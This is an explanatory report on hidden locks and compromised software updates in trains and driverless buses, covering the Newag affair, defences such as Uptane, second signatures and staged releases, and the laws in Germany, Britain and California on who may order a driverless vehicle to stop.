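Researchers reported finding hidden code of this kind in trains from the Polish maker Newag. The regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie had 11 of Newag's Impuls 45WE electric trains, and an independent workshop called SPS maintained them, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*. Several developed unexplained failures and would not run.

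SPS had two trains stuck in its workshop and tried to tow one of them away with another Impuls. When staff coupled them, the working train stopped as well, RAILTARGET reported. Another Impuls broke down in a similar way at a workshop in Szczecin. More than half of the 11 trains were eventually out of service, so the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements.

SPS found no sign of an error. Because it couldn't return the trains, it faced contractual penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (about €462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). Koleje Dolnośląskie decided that SPS lacked the skill to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked. A hidden lock can therefore look like bad workmanship by the repair company, and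 the operator may respond by giving more work to the manufacturer.

Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains. But the 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one, according to RAILTARGET.

SPS then hired Jakub Stępniewicz, Sergiusz Bazański and Michał Kowalczyk, three members of the Polish security research group Dragon Sector. They copied the software from the trains' controllers and *decompiled* it, translating the machine code back into a form that people can read. After two months, they got the trains running.

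The researchers reported code that kept a train from running under certain conditions. The trains failed to start after maintenance by other companies or after travelling 1 million km, and several stopped working after 21 November 2022, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. Some of the code allegedly used a train's location to lock the train at rival workshops. By the end of 2023, the researchers had examined about 30 Impuls trains from several operators and reported locks in roughly two dozen.

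The alleged location check is the detail that most strongly suggests the trains were disabled deliberately. A worn part or a programming mistake can easily keep a train from starting, but such a fault is very unlikely to depend on whether the train is in a competitor's yard.

Whoever wrote the code had decided in advance when these trains would stop working. Nobody had to send them an order, so disconnecting them from the mobile network would not have helped. The reported locks immobilised trains but did not brake moving ones. They caused delays and costs, but put passengers at much less risk than a vehicle stopping in the wrong place would.

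### Who put the code there?

Newag denies causing the failures. In its white paper on the affair, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), the company calls the accusation an obvious absurdity and a lie. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and its reputation depends on selling reliable trains.

This argument is fairly weak. A small part of a company's business can still be worth protecting, and the managers who run it may have different incentives from the company as a whole. More importantly, the lack of a motive doesn't explain how the code got onto the trains.

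Newag has a better argument about authorship. According to Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*, the company says that it told the authorities in 2022 about unauthorised interference with its trains, and that nobody has produced evidence that it installed the software. Software copied from a train shows what was on that train at the time, but not necessarily who wrote it.

It still seems unlikely that an outsider planted the locks. An outsider would have had to alter trains belonging to several operators, in a way that mainly hurt Newag's competitors in the maintenance business. Newag also states in its copyright suit that the Dragon Sector researchers installed no modified software. If that is true, they can't have planted the locks.

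Investigators could answer the question with better records. Newag should have archived copies of its source code and a list of the versions it installed on each train. Investigators could compare these with the software the researchers recovered. If the trains had accepted only digitally signed software, the signature would also have tied each version to whoever held the signing key.

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement and is seeking €1.37 million, as Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. The Polish competition authority and prosecutors also took up the case.

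In March 2024, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began a separate audit of a 2016 contract for 17 Newag trains in the West Pomeranian region. The bureau was looking for technical features meant to limit competition for servicing, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. As of late 2026, none of these proceedings is known to have produced a final ruling on who wrote the locks.

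The copyright dispute matters to other operators too, because Newag argues that decompiling its software was unlawful. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if this means disabling one of its functions. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and must respect the terms of its contract. The ruling seems to help an operator whose trains won't start. It is less clear whether an operator may decompile the software of a working bus just to check that it contains no lock.

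### What each method can find

The Oslo connection and the Polish locks provide a useful check on the methods, because each investigation found a different kind of problem.

| Method | Would it find a connection like the one in Oslo? | Would it find locks like those in Poland? |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown and network test, as at Ruter | Yes | Probably not, unless the engineers also read the controllers' software |
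| Document review, as at Movia | Only if the documents describe the connection | No, if the documents leave out the lock |
| Maker's assurance, as in Singapore | Only if the maker knows about it and discloses it | Only if the maker knows about it and admits it |
| Analysis of recovered firmware, as at SPS | Partly, because the code shows what a controller accepts but not whether the SIM card works | Yes |

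A teardown shows which outside connections a bus has and which parts of the bus they reach. It is much less reliable for finding a lock that activates only under a particular condition. For example, a train that travels 500 km a day takes about five and a half years to reach 1 million km, so a test lasting a few weeks would miss a lock set to activate at that distance. Engineers can feed the controller a false distance, date or position, but they would have to guess which one triggers the lock.

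Reading the firmware avoids this problem, because the condition is visible in the code even if it has never been met. But the work is slow, and three skilled people needed two months for the Polish trains even though they already knew something was wrong. Engineers checking a healthy bus would have no fault to guide them through its many control units, though the battery controller and the gateway would be sensible places to start.

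Firmware analysis also applies only to the version that the engineers examined. If the maker can send an over-the-air update the next day, a clean result is weak evidence of how the bus will behave next month. The operator therefore also needs to know who can change the software. It can check whether one analysis applies to the rest of the fleet by comparing digital fingerprints of the firmware.

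A maker's assurance is the weakest evidence, but it can be useful if the question is precise. An operator should ask whether any signal from outside the vehicle can change the software or settings of the battery, drive or brake controllers, and whether the software contains any condition that keeps the vehicle from moving. Engineers can test a specific written answer, and the operator may be able to claim damages if the answer is false.

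An operator can test one bus of each model instead of every bus. Movia's weekday fleet comes from eight makers, so Movia would need at least eight teardowns, and more if any maker supplied several models. If each maker supplied only one model, testing one Yutong bus would cover 43% of that fleet, and also testing one from BYD, another Chinese maker, would raise the total to 64%.

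## How could a compromised update disable or hijack the stop, and which defences work?

A compromised update could disable a bus's remote stop, trigger it, give someone else control of it or leave the bus unable to start. Digital signatures work well against an outsider who alters an update on its way to the bus, but they don't help if the company that signs the software is compromised or hostile. The best protection then is probably to require a second signature from the operator or an independent laboratory, and never to update the whole fleet at once. No malicious update to a driverless bus is known, so the evidence comes from an update standard for road vehicles, laboratory work on control units, a faulty update to ordinary cars and the debate about Oslo's buses, which have drivers.

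### From source code to the first restart

Suppose a supplier finds a fault in the brake controller it makes for a driverless bus. The corrected firmware goes through six steps:

1. Programmers at the supplier change the source code, the text in which people write software. The operator has to trust them, along with anyone whose ready-made code they include.
2. A build server translates the source code into firmware. Anyone who administers this server could add something that isn't in the source code.
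3. The supplier, the vendor or both sign the firmware. The bus will trust whoever can use their signing keys.
4. An update server decides which buses get the firmware and sends it to them. The vendor may not run this server alone, since Sghaier and colleagues describe third parties that stay in constant contact with the manufacturer to operate over-the-air updates.
5. The telematics unit downloads the firmware and passes it through the gateway to the brake controller, which checks the signature and stores the firmware. This step relies on the software already on the bus.
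6. The brake controller restarts. A small *boot program* runs first and starts the new firmware, so the operator also has to trust the boot program and the keys stored with it.

Later steps rarely correct a problem introduced in an earlier one. If someone adds malicious code in step 1, the build server compiles it, the supplier signs it and the bus installs it as a genuine update.

### What a bad update can do to the stop

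A compromised update could disable the stop by making the safety controller ignore stop orders or the gateway discard them. A daily test in the depot would normally catch this. But malicious code could let the stop work in the depot and disable it on the road, so staff should sometimes test it on the route as well, with the bus empty.

An update could also make the bus stop without a valid order. Signing stop orders doesn't prevent this, because the update has replaced the software that checks the signatures. Every bus with the same firmware could brake at the same moment.

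A compromised update could give an intruder control of the stop. The safety controller uses a public key to check that orders come from the control room. If an update replaces that key with the intruder's, the controller will accept the intruder's orders and reject those from the control room, which can then neither stop the bus nor release it. The key should therefore be stored in memory that ordinary updates can't overwrite, and changing it should require a technician on the bus.

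Finally, the update may leave the bus unable to restart, for example by damaging a boot program or preventing the battery controller from connecting the battery. The bus may then be unable to receive a correction over the air. If a technician needs two hours per bus, 20 technicians working eight-hour days would take 12.5 days to repair 1,000 buses.

### Who might send it

An outsider who breaks into the update service controls step 4. They can withhold updates, resend old ones or send firmware to the wrong buses, but they can't sign new firmware unless the signing keys can be reached from the server. Experts found security flaws in one such service, an update platform used by Yutong.

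A compromised component supplier is harder to detect, because its firmware arrives through the normal channel with a valid signature. Several bus makers may use the same brake controller, so one bad update could affect several cities. The damage is smaller if each bus accepts the supplier's signature only for that supplier's own components.

The vendor can usually influence every step. It might disable a customer's buses during a commercial dispute, or because its government orders it to. Safeguards that the vendor runs are of little use against this, because the vendor can switch them off. An operator that worries about its vendor therefore needs at least one check that the vendor can't bypass.

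### What a signature proves

Firmware signatures work like the signatures on stop orders. The signer uses a secret key to sign the firmware's digital fingerprint, and the brake controller checks the signature with the matching public key.

A successful signature check shows that the firmware hasn't changed since someone with access to the secret key signed it. It doesn't show what the firmware does, whether anyone tested it, or whether the signer had any right to use the key. A thief with the key can produce a valid signature, and so can a hostile vendor.

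An ordinary mistake can get through in the same way. In October 2025, an over-the-air update caused some plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers to lose drive power, which was in effect an accidental remote stop. Owners reported that this happened while they were driving, in some cases at motorway speed. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew the update and sent out a correction. Checking the signature would not have blocked the update, because it came from the manufacturer through its normal channel.

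A signature also doesn't show that firmware is up to date. An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so an intruder could send it again. To prevent this, each release can carry a number, and the control unit can refuse any release numbered lower than the one it already has. This *rollback protection* stops an intruder from bringing back old flaws, but it doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws in the newest version.

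### How Uptane divides the trust

Uptane is an open standard for vehicle updates, designed to limit the damage when somebody breaks into part of the update system. It does this mainly by keeping the firmware and its installation instructions in two separate repositories with different keys. The standard covers cars, lorries and motorcycles, and could also be used for automated shuttles.

The *Image repository* holds the firmware and signed descriptions of it. People manage this repository and might add to it only every two weeks or every month, so they can keep its most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box.

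The *Director repository* specifies which firmware each vehicle should install. It must respond automatically whenever a vehicle makes contact, so most of its keys must be online, where an intruder could use them.

An update to the brake controller would then work like this:

1. Each control unit on the bus signs a report of the firmware it is running. One of them, called the *Primary*, collects the reports and sends them to the Director.
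2. The Director compares the reports with its database of the bus's control units, chooses compatible firmware and signs instructions for that particular bus.
3. The Primary downloads these instructions and the Image repository's description of the firmware. It continues only if both sets of signatures are valid and the two descriptions match.
4. The Primary downloads the firmware, checks its fingerprint and passes it to the brake controller, which makes its own check before installing it.

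Each repository has four *roles*, which are people or machines that each sign one kind of information. Uptane's deployment guide suggests how many keys each role might need in the Image repository.

| Role | Information it signs | What this prevents | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for all four roles | A stolen key remaining valid after its discovery | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and fingerprint of each firmware file | Installation of an altered file | 3 of 4 |
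| Snapshot | Which versions of the Targets information belong together | Mixing of files from different releases | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | Which Snapshot is the newest | An old release passing for the newest one | 1 of 2 |

Requiring signatures from three of four keys makes the theft or loss of a key less harmful. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. A thief then has about a one in 250,000 chance of getting the three keys needed. If each key also has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance that too few remain to sign an update is about 0.06%, compared with 1% for a single key. But the keys are not independent if they are all in the same safe, or if all the signers approve whatever the same build server shows them.

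Requiring more keys for the Director's online roles would not make them safer, because an intruder on the server could use them all. The Director's instructions should expire quickly, for example after a day, so that an attacker cannot keep sending a bus outdated ones. The bus needs a reliable clock to enforce this. The deployment guide advises against taking the time from GPS, because civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate.

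Expiry of the signed information should block only new installations. According to the guide, a control unit should still be able to start with its existing firmware afterwards. Otherwise, a vendor could immobilise a fleet by no longer signing anything.

The Image repository can also let a supplier sign the firmware for its own components. An attacker who steals a key from the company that makes the door controller then can't use it to approve brake firmware. The standard also allows the vendor to require several parties to sign the same file, so the vendor could require an independent tester to approve every update to the safety controller.

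### What Uptane leaves open

An intruder who takes over only the Director can't install fake firmware on a control unit that checks both repositories, but can still choose among genuine files. Release numbers prevent a return to old versions, and hardware identifiers in the Image repository's descriptions stop a brake controller from installing door firmware, for example. The intruder may still be able to combine versions that don't work together or withhold a security fix.

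Some control units are too slow or have too little memory for the full check. Uptane lets them check only the Director's signature, which is a much weaker check. Someone with the Director's key who can send messages on the bus's internal network could install malicious firmware on such a unit. The safety, brake and battery controllers should therefore make the full check or accept updates only by cable.

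Settings need the same protection as firmware. Uptane allows the Director to send individual vehicles settings that the Image repository hasn't signed, which is convenient for switching on a navigation feature. But if the battery controller had a setting that kept the battery disconnected, someone who broke into the Director could immobilise the bus without changing any firmware. The guide recommends using the Image repository for settings on security-critical units, although this gives operators somewhat less flexibility.

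Recovery from a break-in can be slow. The holders of the offline Root keys can cancel the stolen keys and issue new ones, but units that make only the weaker check can't replace their keys over the air. After a break-in at the Director, the guide recommends considering a manual update and safety inspection of every vehicle. If attackers have stolen the vendor's main Image repository keys, it recommends updating all vehicles manually.

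Uptane's security model also assumes that no attacker controls both repositories. The standard explicitly excludes malicious code in a trusted package and break-ins at the build server. Because the vendor normally runs both repositories, separating them does little to restrain the vendor.

### Checks on the bus

*Secure boot* checks firmware each time a control unit starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the boot program's signature, and the boot program then checks the firmware. This catches firmware that someone altered after installation, for instance with a cable in the depot, but does not stop malicious firmware that has a valid signature.

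Secure boot can also strand a working bus. If the power fails halfway through an update, the firmware may be incomplete, and the controller will refuse to run it. A common solution is to store two copies of the firmware and install the update over the one that isn't running. If the new copy fails its self-tests, the controller automatically returns to the old one. However, Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patchlings* that such designs either don't fully remove the risk or make the hardware considerably more expensive.

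An automatic return to the previous firmware works best when the new firmware fails at once. It might not have helped with the Jeep fault, which appeared on the road, and attackers can write malicious firmware that passes its own tests. The return must wait until the bus is parked, because restarting a brake controller at 40 km/h would be dangerous.

Rollback protection can block an automatic return to the previous version. If the controller records the new release number immediately, it will reject the old version even when the new one turns out to be faulty. The vendor could wait a week before raising the minimum accepted release number. That would let the operator go back quickly, but it would also let an intruder reinstall the old version to restore a flaw.

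Several control units may have to change together. If the safety controller gets new firmware and the brake controller keeps its old version, the brake controller may no longer recognise requests to brake. Uptane doesn't guarantee that such a group of updates succeeds or fails as a whole. Its guide suggests that a gateway can first instruct every unit to prepare and let them switch only when all are ready, if they have enough memory. The depot should test the complete path from the control room to the wheels after updating any unit on it.

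*Remote attestation* lets the operator check what is installed on a bus from outside it. Each control unit sends a signed report containing its identity and its firmware's fingerprint, which the operator compares with the fingerprint of the approved version. Each report also includes a number that changes every time, which prevents an intruder from resending an old report.

These reports can be large. *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) measured 98.6 kilobytes for a vehicle with 100 control units that used Uptane, and the server took about 15 seconds to check them. The paper calls this a serious obstacle to frequent checks. That may be true for a carmaker with millions of vehicles, but 1,000 buses reporting once a day would send less than 100 megabytes in total, and one computer could check their reports in about four hours. The paper's alternative is an 809-byte mathematical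 proof that the server checks in about 2 seconds without learning the vehicle's configuration. An operator may prefer the longer report because it lists the version on every controller.

An intruder who fully controls a control unit may falsify its firmware report. The signing key should therefore be in protected hardware that creates the report itself. Even then, attestation can only show that the bus has the approved version, not whether that version is malicious. Once somebody discovers the problem, the operator can use the reports to see which buses are affected.

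### Finding bad code before the bus installs it

An independent laboratory can detect tampering on the build server by rebuilding the firmware from the same source code. In a *reproducible build*, the same code and tools always produce identical firmware. If the laboratory's fingerprint differs from the vendor's, somebody has to explain why. If they match, the laboratory knows that the vendor's firmware was built from the source code it received, but it still has to read that code.

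Reviewers cannot realistically read all the code in a vehicle. Vehicles contained about 200 million lines on average in 2020, according to Liu and colleagues, and at 200 lines an hour one reviewer would need a million hours. A safety controller with 5,000 lines would take 25 hours, and later reviews could concentrate on the lines that had changed. Reviewers should therefore start with the few controllers that can stop the bus, and look particularly for conditions that depend on a date, place or distance.

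Code review is fairly good at finding an obvious lock, but much worse at finding a deliberate flaw that looks accidental. For example, several reviewers might overlook a rare timing error that makes the controller miss a stop order.

Another defence is to record how the software was made. With *in-toto*, a framework that the Uptane guide recommends considering, each person or machine in the process signs a record of what they received and produced. The vendor can then check that only authorised people and machines carried out the required steps. Scudo, a design published by Uptane's community, combines these records with Uptane. These records can expose a file swapped between the build server and the signing desk, but not malicious code from an authorised programmer.

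### A staged release to 1,000 buses

In a *staged release*, a small group of vehicles gets an update first. Suppose an operator with 1,000 buses installs an update on 20 of them and waits 72 hours before updating the rest. If the update keeps buses from starting, only those 20 are out of service. The 20 technicians in the earlier example could repair them in two hours, compared with twelve and a half days for all 1,000.

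The first group of buses should cover different routes and include every model that will get the update. They also need to carry passengers during the 72 hours, because a fault like the Jeep's may not appear in a parked vehicle.

Twenty buses are too few to reveal a rare fault reliably. If a fault has a 10% chance of appearing on each bus within 72 hours, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it has a 1% chance, the figure falls to 18%. Adding another 200 buses would raise it to 89%, so it makes sense to update 20 buses first, then 200 more, then the rest of the fleet.

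A staged rollout won't catch malicious code that activates after the trial ends. Suppose the first 20 buses install an update on 1 March, and it contains code that will keep the battery disconnected from 1 June. The buses run normally for 72 hours, so on 4 March the operator releases the update to the remaining 980. On 1 June, none of the 1,000 buses starts. A 30-day trial would have missed the code too. The locks that researchers reported on Newag's trains also depended on conditions that a short trial could miss.

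The wait is still useful if a laboratory examines the firmware in the meantime. The operator should also choose the first group itself and compare the firmware fingerprints on all the buses. Otherwise, a hostile vendor could send harmless firmware to the first 20 buses and a different version to the rest.

How well each defence works depends on who sends the bad update:

| Defence | Outsider in the update service | Compromised supplier | Hostile vendor |
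|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Blocks firmware without a valid signature | No help if the supplier signs it | No help |
| Rollback protection | Blocks the return of old flaws | Little help | No help, since the vendor sets the release numbers |
| Remote attestation | Can reveal unapproved firmware | Shows which buses have the bad version once somebody identifies it | Same, if the operator gets the reports and the hardware is trustworthy |
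| Separate roles and several keys | Strong if the main keys are offline | Limits the damage to that supplier's components | No help if the vendor holds all the keys |
| Reproducible build | Detects a swapped file if the bus's fingerprint is compared | Detects a corrupted build server | Detects firmware that doesn't match the source code |
| Independent code review | No help against a file swapped later | May find malicious code | May find it, if the vendor hands over the real code |
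| Staged release | Limits immediate faults if the intruder can't skip the wait | Limits immediate faults | Limits immediate faults only if the operator controls the release |
| Automatic return | Helps if the firmware fails its first tests | Same | Little help, because the vendor writes the tests |

### Holding updates at a local gateway

Ruter wants to give the buyer some of this control. In 2025, it said it was introducing ways to delay signals to its Yutong buses and gain insight into updates before they arrived. It was also developing firewalls to ensure local control. A gateway of this kind could hold an update that the vendor had sent to 1,000 buses and release it to only 20.

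Inspecting an update is much harder than holding it back. Breivik and Tjomsland wrote in *ITS Norway mener* (2026) that outsiders have no open access to the update process because manufacturers control it, encrypt it and treat it as their intellectual property. Breivik works for ITS Norway, an association for intelligent transport systems, and Tjomsland for the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Lion Cage project, which tests Ruter's buses. Without the vendor's help, a gateway may detect only an update's arrival time, size and source.

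The buyer could require the vendor to give an independent laboratory an unencrypted copy of the firmware. The laboratory would examine it and send the operator that copy's fingerprint. After the firmware was installed on the first few buses, the operator could compare the fingerprint with the buses' attestation reports. A match would show that the buses were running the firmware the laboratory had examined, provided the reports were reliable.

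A gateway adds a new point from which someone could block updates to the whole fleet. It protects only the connections that pass through it, and it can't remove a lock already on the bus. But it lets the operator refuse new software during a crisis without decrypting anything.

### A second signature

The bus itself could also reject any update that the operator hasn't signed. Uptane's guide describes two ways to do this for organisations that manage their own fleets, such as rental companies or the military.

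In the simpler version, the vendor runs the Image repository and the operator runs the Director, so a vehicle installs only firmware that the vendor has signed and the operator has ordered. However, an intruder who breaks into the Director could order harmful combinations of genuine files.

In the stricter version, the vendor keeps its own Image and Director repositories, the operator adds a second Director, and the bus installs an update only if all three agree. An intruder who controls only one Director then can't choose a harmful combination. But either company can block an urgent fix, and they have to coordinate every release.

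Both versions work as intended only on control units that can do the full check. A weaker unit may be able to check only one signature, so the vendor and operator would have to decide whose signature it checks. Hardware that can check every signature is the better choice for controllers that can stop the bus.

The vendor also writes the software that checks the signatures, and could leave a way around the check. A laboratory should therefore try to install a harmless update that only the vendor has signed, through every connection, including the diagnostic one, and confirm that the bus refuses it each time. This test can't rule out a hidden bypass, but it would show if the second signature is only a button on the vendor's website and the bus doesn't check for it.

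An operator that gives the second signature on every update without examining it still controls when updates are installed, but gains little protection against hidden code. Several operators could share the cost of having a laboratory examine the updates. Each operator should still decide when to install them, since it knows which buses have to run the next morning.

The guide also mentions a more drastic option, replacing the vendor's keys on the vehicle with an outside party's own. A city could do this if its vendor became hostile or went bankrupt, but it would then need somebody to write and test firmware for the bus. The vendor has to design the vehicle to allow the replacement, which should require physical access because a remote version would let an intruder take control of all the bus's software updates.

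### Would removing the SIM card be enough?

In an August 2026 debate in the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, Breivik and Tjomsland said Ruter's 2025 tests had not shown that removing a bus's SIM card deals with the risk. They were replying to a claim that operators could easily handle the risk this way. The testers had only suggested isolating or disconnecting the whole communication module that contains the card. Cecilie Kroglund, a state secretary in the Norwegian government, also said there was no basis for calling removal of the card an effective measure.

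Breivik and Tjomsland list other ways to influence a modern vehicle from outside, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals. A bus might also have an embedded SIM, a chip that does the same job as a SIM card and may be hard to find. Breivik and Tjomsland announced that tests in autumn 2026 would include removing the SIM card, but wrote that the solution was already clearly not so simple.

An empty card slot doesn't prove that a bus is offline, because the bus may have other connections. But a list of possible connections doesn't show that any of them reaches the battery controller on a particular bus. Ruter reported only one route between the Yutong bus's critical functions and the outside world. The bus could still have several radios if they all lead to the same internal link. In that case, cutting the link would protect the critical functions better than removing one card.

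A useful test would take place in a hall that blocks outside radio signals. Engineers would remove the SIM card, provide mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections that they control, and check whether anything still reached the bus's battery controller. They should also leave the bus disconnected for several weeks and check that it still starts, since some software may stop working without regular contact with its maker.

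Even a successful test would have limited value for a driverless bus, which needs a mobile connection to its control room. The operator would have to keep that connection and block the vendor's access separately.

### When a delayed update is the greater danger

Blocking updates leaves known flaws unfixed. According to Liu and colleagues, software problems accounted for 46% of US vehicle recalls in 2024, up from 14.2% a year earlier, and affected 13.4 million vehicles. Most were presumably ordinary faults, not security flaws, but a bus with a known braking fault is dangerous even if nobody attacks it. The Bendix update for truck brake controllers fixed both kinds of problem.

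Fixes are often slow even before the operator delays them. Liu and colleagues write that changes to safety-critical firmware can require months of new validation. Meanwhile, attackers may be getting faster. Tangade and colleagues say that the "zero-day vulnerability window", roughly the time available to deal with a new flaw before someone exploits it, is shrinking from an average of 771 days to less than an hour. Such a short window is unlikely to be typical for bus controllers, which are harder to obtain and study than office software, but a six-month review process is still hard to justify.

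Whether to delay an update for inspection depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two weeks of inspection reduces the chance that an update disables the fleet from 0.2% to 0.05%, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points. If attackers have a 10% chance per year of using the old flaw to disable the fleet, two more weeks of exposure add about 0.4 percentage points of risk, so waiting adds more risk than it removes. The two risks are equal when the chance of an attack is about 4% per year, and during a wave of attacks that chance could be far higher.

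Smaller updates would make the choice easier. Liu and colleagues built Patchlings, a system that adds a correction to a control unit while it is running, without erasing the original firmware. Each correction applies only to chosen tasks and has a fixed time limit, so engineers should have less to validate. On an automotive test board, the system made the firmware about 6 to 7% larger, and calling an active correction added less than 4 millionths of a second. A short correction is also easier for an outside laboratory to read than a complete new version.

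Patchlings hasn't gone through safety certification, which Liu and colleagues leave to manufacturers and their suppliers. Even a small patch can do great harm if it changes the line of code that accepts a stop command, so it needs the same signatures as a full update.

Operators need a faster procedure for urgent fixes, but an attacker could exploit it by making a malicious update look urgent. The faster procedure should therefore shorten the inspection and the wait between groups but still require the second signature. While the laboratory examines the fix, the gateway can block the connection that exposes the flaw, if the bus can run safely without that connection.

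The safety controller should seldom need this procedure, but the driving computer and telematics unit have many more connections and will need urgent fixes more often. If one of those fixes is malicious, the control room can still stop the bus, as long as the fix can't also change the safety controller.

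## Who may order a driverless vehicle to stop today?

In Germany, Britain and California, the companies that build or run a driverless vehicle control its remote stop. Officials can give those companies orders, close areas to their vehicles or take away their permits, but none of the three legal systems is known to give a state agency its own remote stop control. The laws cover driverless vehicles in general, but most of the experience with them comes from robotaxis. On railways, by contrast, whoever manages the track can stop another company's train directly.

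### Four powers that are easy to confuse

If a gas main breaks under a street where driverless buses run, a dispatcher in the operator's control room can press a stop button, and the bus begins to slow down within seconds. A fire officer in the street has no such button but may have the legal power to order the dispatcher to press it, which takes longer. If somebody answers the officer's call after 30 seconds and needs another minute to find the right bus, a bus travelling at 40 km/h will have gone 1 km further.

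The officer may also be able to close the area to driverless vehicles. Unlike a stop order, this requires buses already inside to keep moving until they are out. Finally, a regulator can withdraw the company's permission to operate, either on certain roads or everywhere. The company then has to take its vehicles out of service. If it refuses, the regulator can punish it but can't stop the buses itself.

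Only the dispatcher uses a remote kill switch. The fire officer and the regulator rely on company staff to carry out their orders, so those orders have little effect if nobody answers, the control room has lost contact with the bus, or an intruder has taken over the control room.

### Germany: a named person at the controls

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. In its bill to the Bundestag, the government explained that Germany needed a national law because EU approval rules were still written for vehicles with drivers.

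The Act replaces the driver with *technical supervision*, a person who must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a consulting firm's paper on the draft law, explains that the supervisor can otherwise only approve or specify manoeuvres, while the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering itself.

Under the German Act, deactivation orders the driving system to bring the vehicle into a minimal risk state rather than simply cutting the power, so it works properly only if that system does. The Act itself doesn't require a separate safety controller in case the driving system malfunctions. Deactivation is more binding than the supervisor's other instructions, because the vehicle must always accept it but must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

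Passengers can deactivate the vehicle too. The original bill mentioned only technical supervision, and a parliamentary committee added the vehicle's occupants, according to the Bundestag record of the changes. This is a sensible backup on a small shuttle, but on a full city bus it also lets any one of 50 people stop the service.

The owner, which for a city bus would usually be the bus company, must maintain the vehicle and make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks. The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle without delay when its systems signal the need to, and contact the passengers once the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk state. The maker must provide a manual and training. If it discovers tampering with the vehicle or its radio link, it must inform the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the responsible state authority. An accompanying ordinance, reproduced on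 Verkehrslexikon, sets further requirements for the maker, owner and supervisor.

The supervisor must be a natural person. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks the government to let companies fill the role as well. This would suit a control room where staff change every eight hours. But technical supervision carries legal liability, according to a Bundestag research paper (2026), and having a named person makes it easier to establish who was responsible when a bus stopped in a tunnel. If a company could take the role, it should still have to record who was on duty.

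In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority normally approves the area where it may run. On federal trunk roads, the federally owned motorway company may approve the area instead. Withdrawing an area approval would end the service there without affecting the same model elsewhere. Bitkom complains that adding a neighbouring road can amount to a completely new approval. This is tedious for operators, but it gives the authorities fairly precise control over where the vehicles go.

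The Act requires the owner to keep records that are useful for investigating a remote stop: the vehicle's position, the times when the driving function was switched on and off, the software version, and commands that reached the vehicle from outside. The owner must store this data when the supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses. A forged stop order that the vehicle obeyed should therefore appear in the record, unless the intruder could also alter it.

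### Britain: a law that has only partly started

Britain divides responsibility between two companies. According to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the Act makes each authorised vehicle's *authorised self-driving entity* responsible for how the vehicle drives, and requires a licensed operator to oversee any vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge on board. For a driverless bus, the entity would probably be the vendor, and the operator could be the bus company or a specialist firm working for it.

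The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* seems to leave open which of the two must hold the stop control. Ministers can settle this later, since the Act lets them make regulations that require operators to meet the conditions of their licences. One condition could be a remote stop that the operator tests every day. Until such rules exist, a British operator can't simply look up who must be able to stop the bus.

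The state's powers are clearer. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also provides for compliance notices and fines. Police can stop, seize and detain a vehicle, for example if its behaviour presents a danger, according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024). Government inspectors investigate incidents and can search premises and compel people to give information, but stopping vehicles is not their job.

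The police powers apply to a vehicle that an officer can reach. As far as is known, the Act doesn't let an officer stop a bus from a police station. If a bus doesn't recognise the officer's signal, the officer would have to ask the company to stop it remotely.

Much of this had probably not started by late 2026. The August 2024 official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marked the chapter on operator licensing as "prospective", a label the legislation website uses for provisions that have never come into force or whose changes have no start date. The government planned to put the full Act into operation in the second half of 2027, and until then the entity and the licensed operator are mostly plans.

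The main exception is a permit scheme for automated passenger services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, the scheme came into force on 15 May 2026 without the section on civil sanctions for breaking its rules. The government could therefore permit a driverless bus pilot before it could use those sanctions against a company that ignored the permit's conditions. It could still refuse or withdraw the permit, but that would be a severe response to a minor breach.

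Another section that took effect on the same day may eventually help with closing areas. It lets ministers require local traffic authorities to supply information about their traffic rules so that automated vehicles can receive it. This could work well for a street that closes every Sunday, but it is less useful for a gas leak, when the fire service needs vehicles to leave within minutes, before any traffic authority has recorded a closure.

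### California: two minutes to send the order

California has the most detailed rules on what officials can demand in an emergency. They are in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 38751*, 2024). The section makes the manufacturer responsible for meeting them. Waymo both makes its driving system and runs its own service, but if a city ran a driverless shuttle, the shuttle's vendor would still be responsible.

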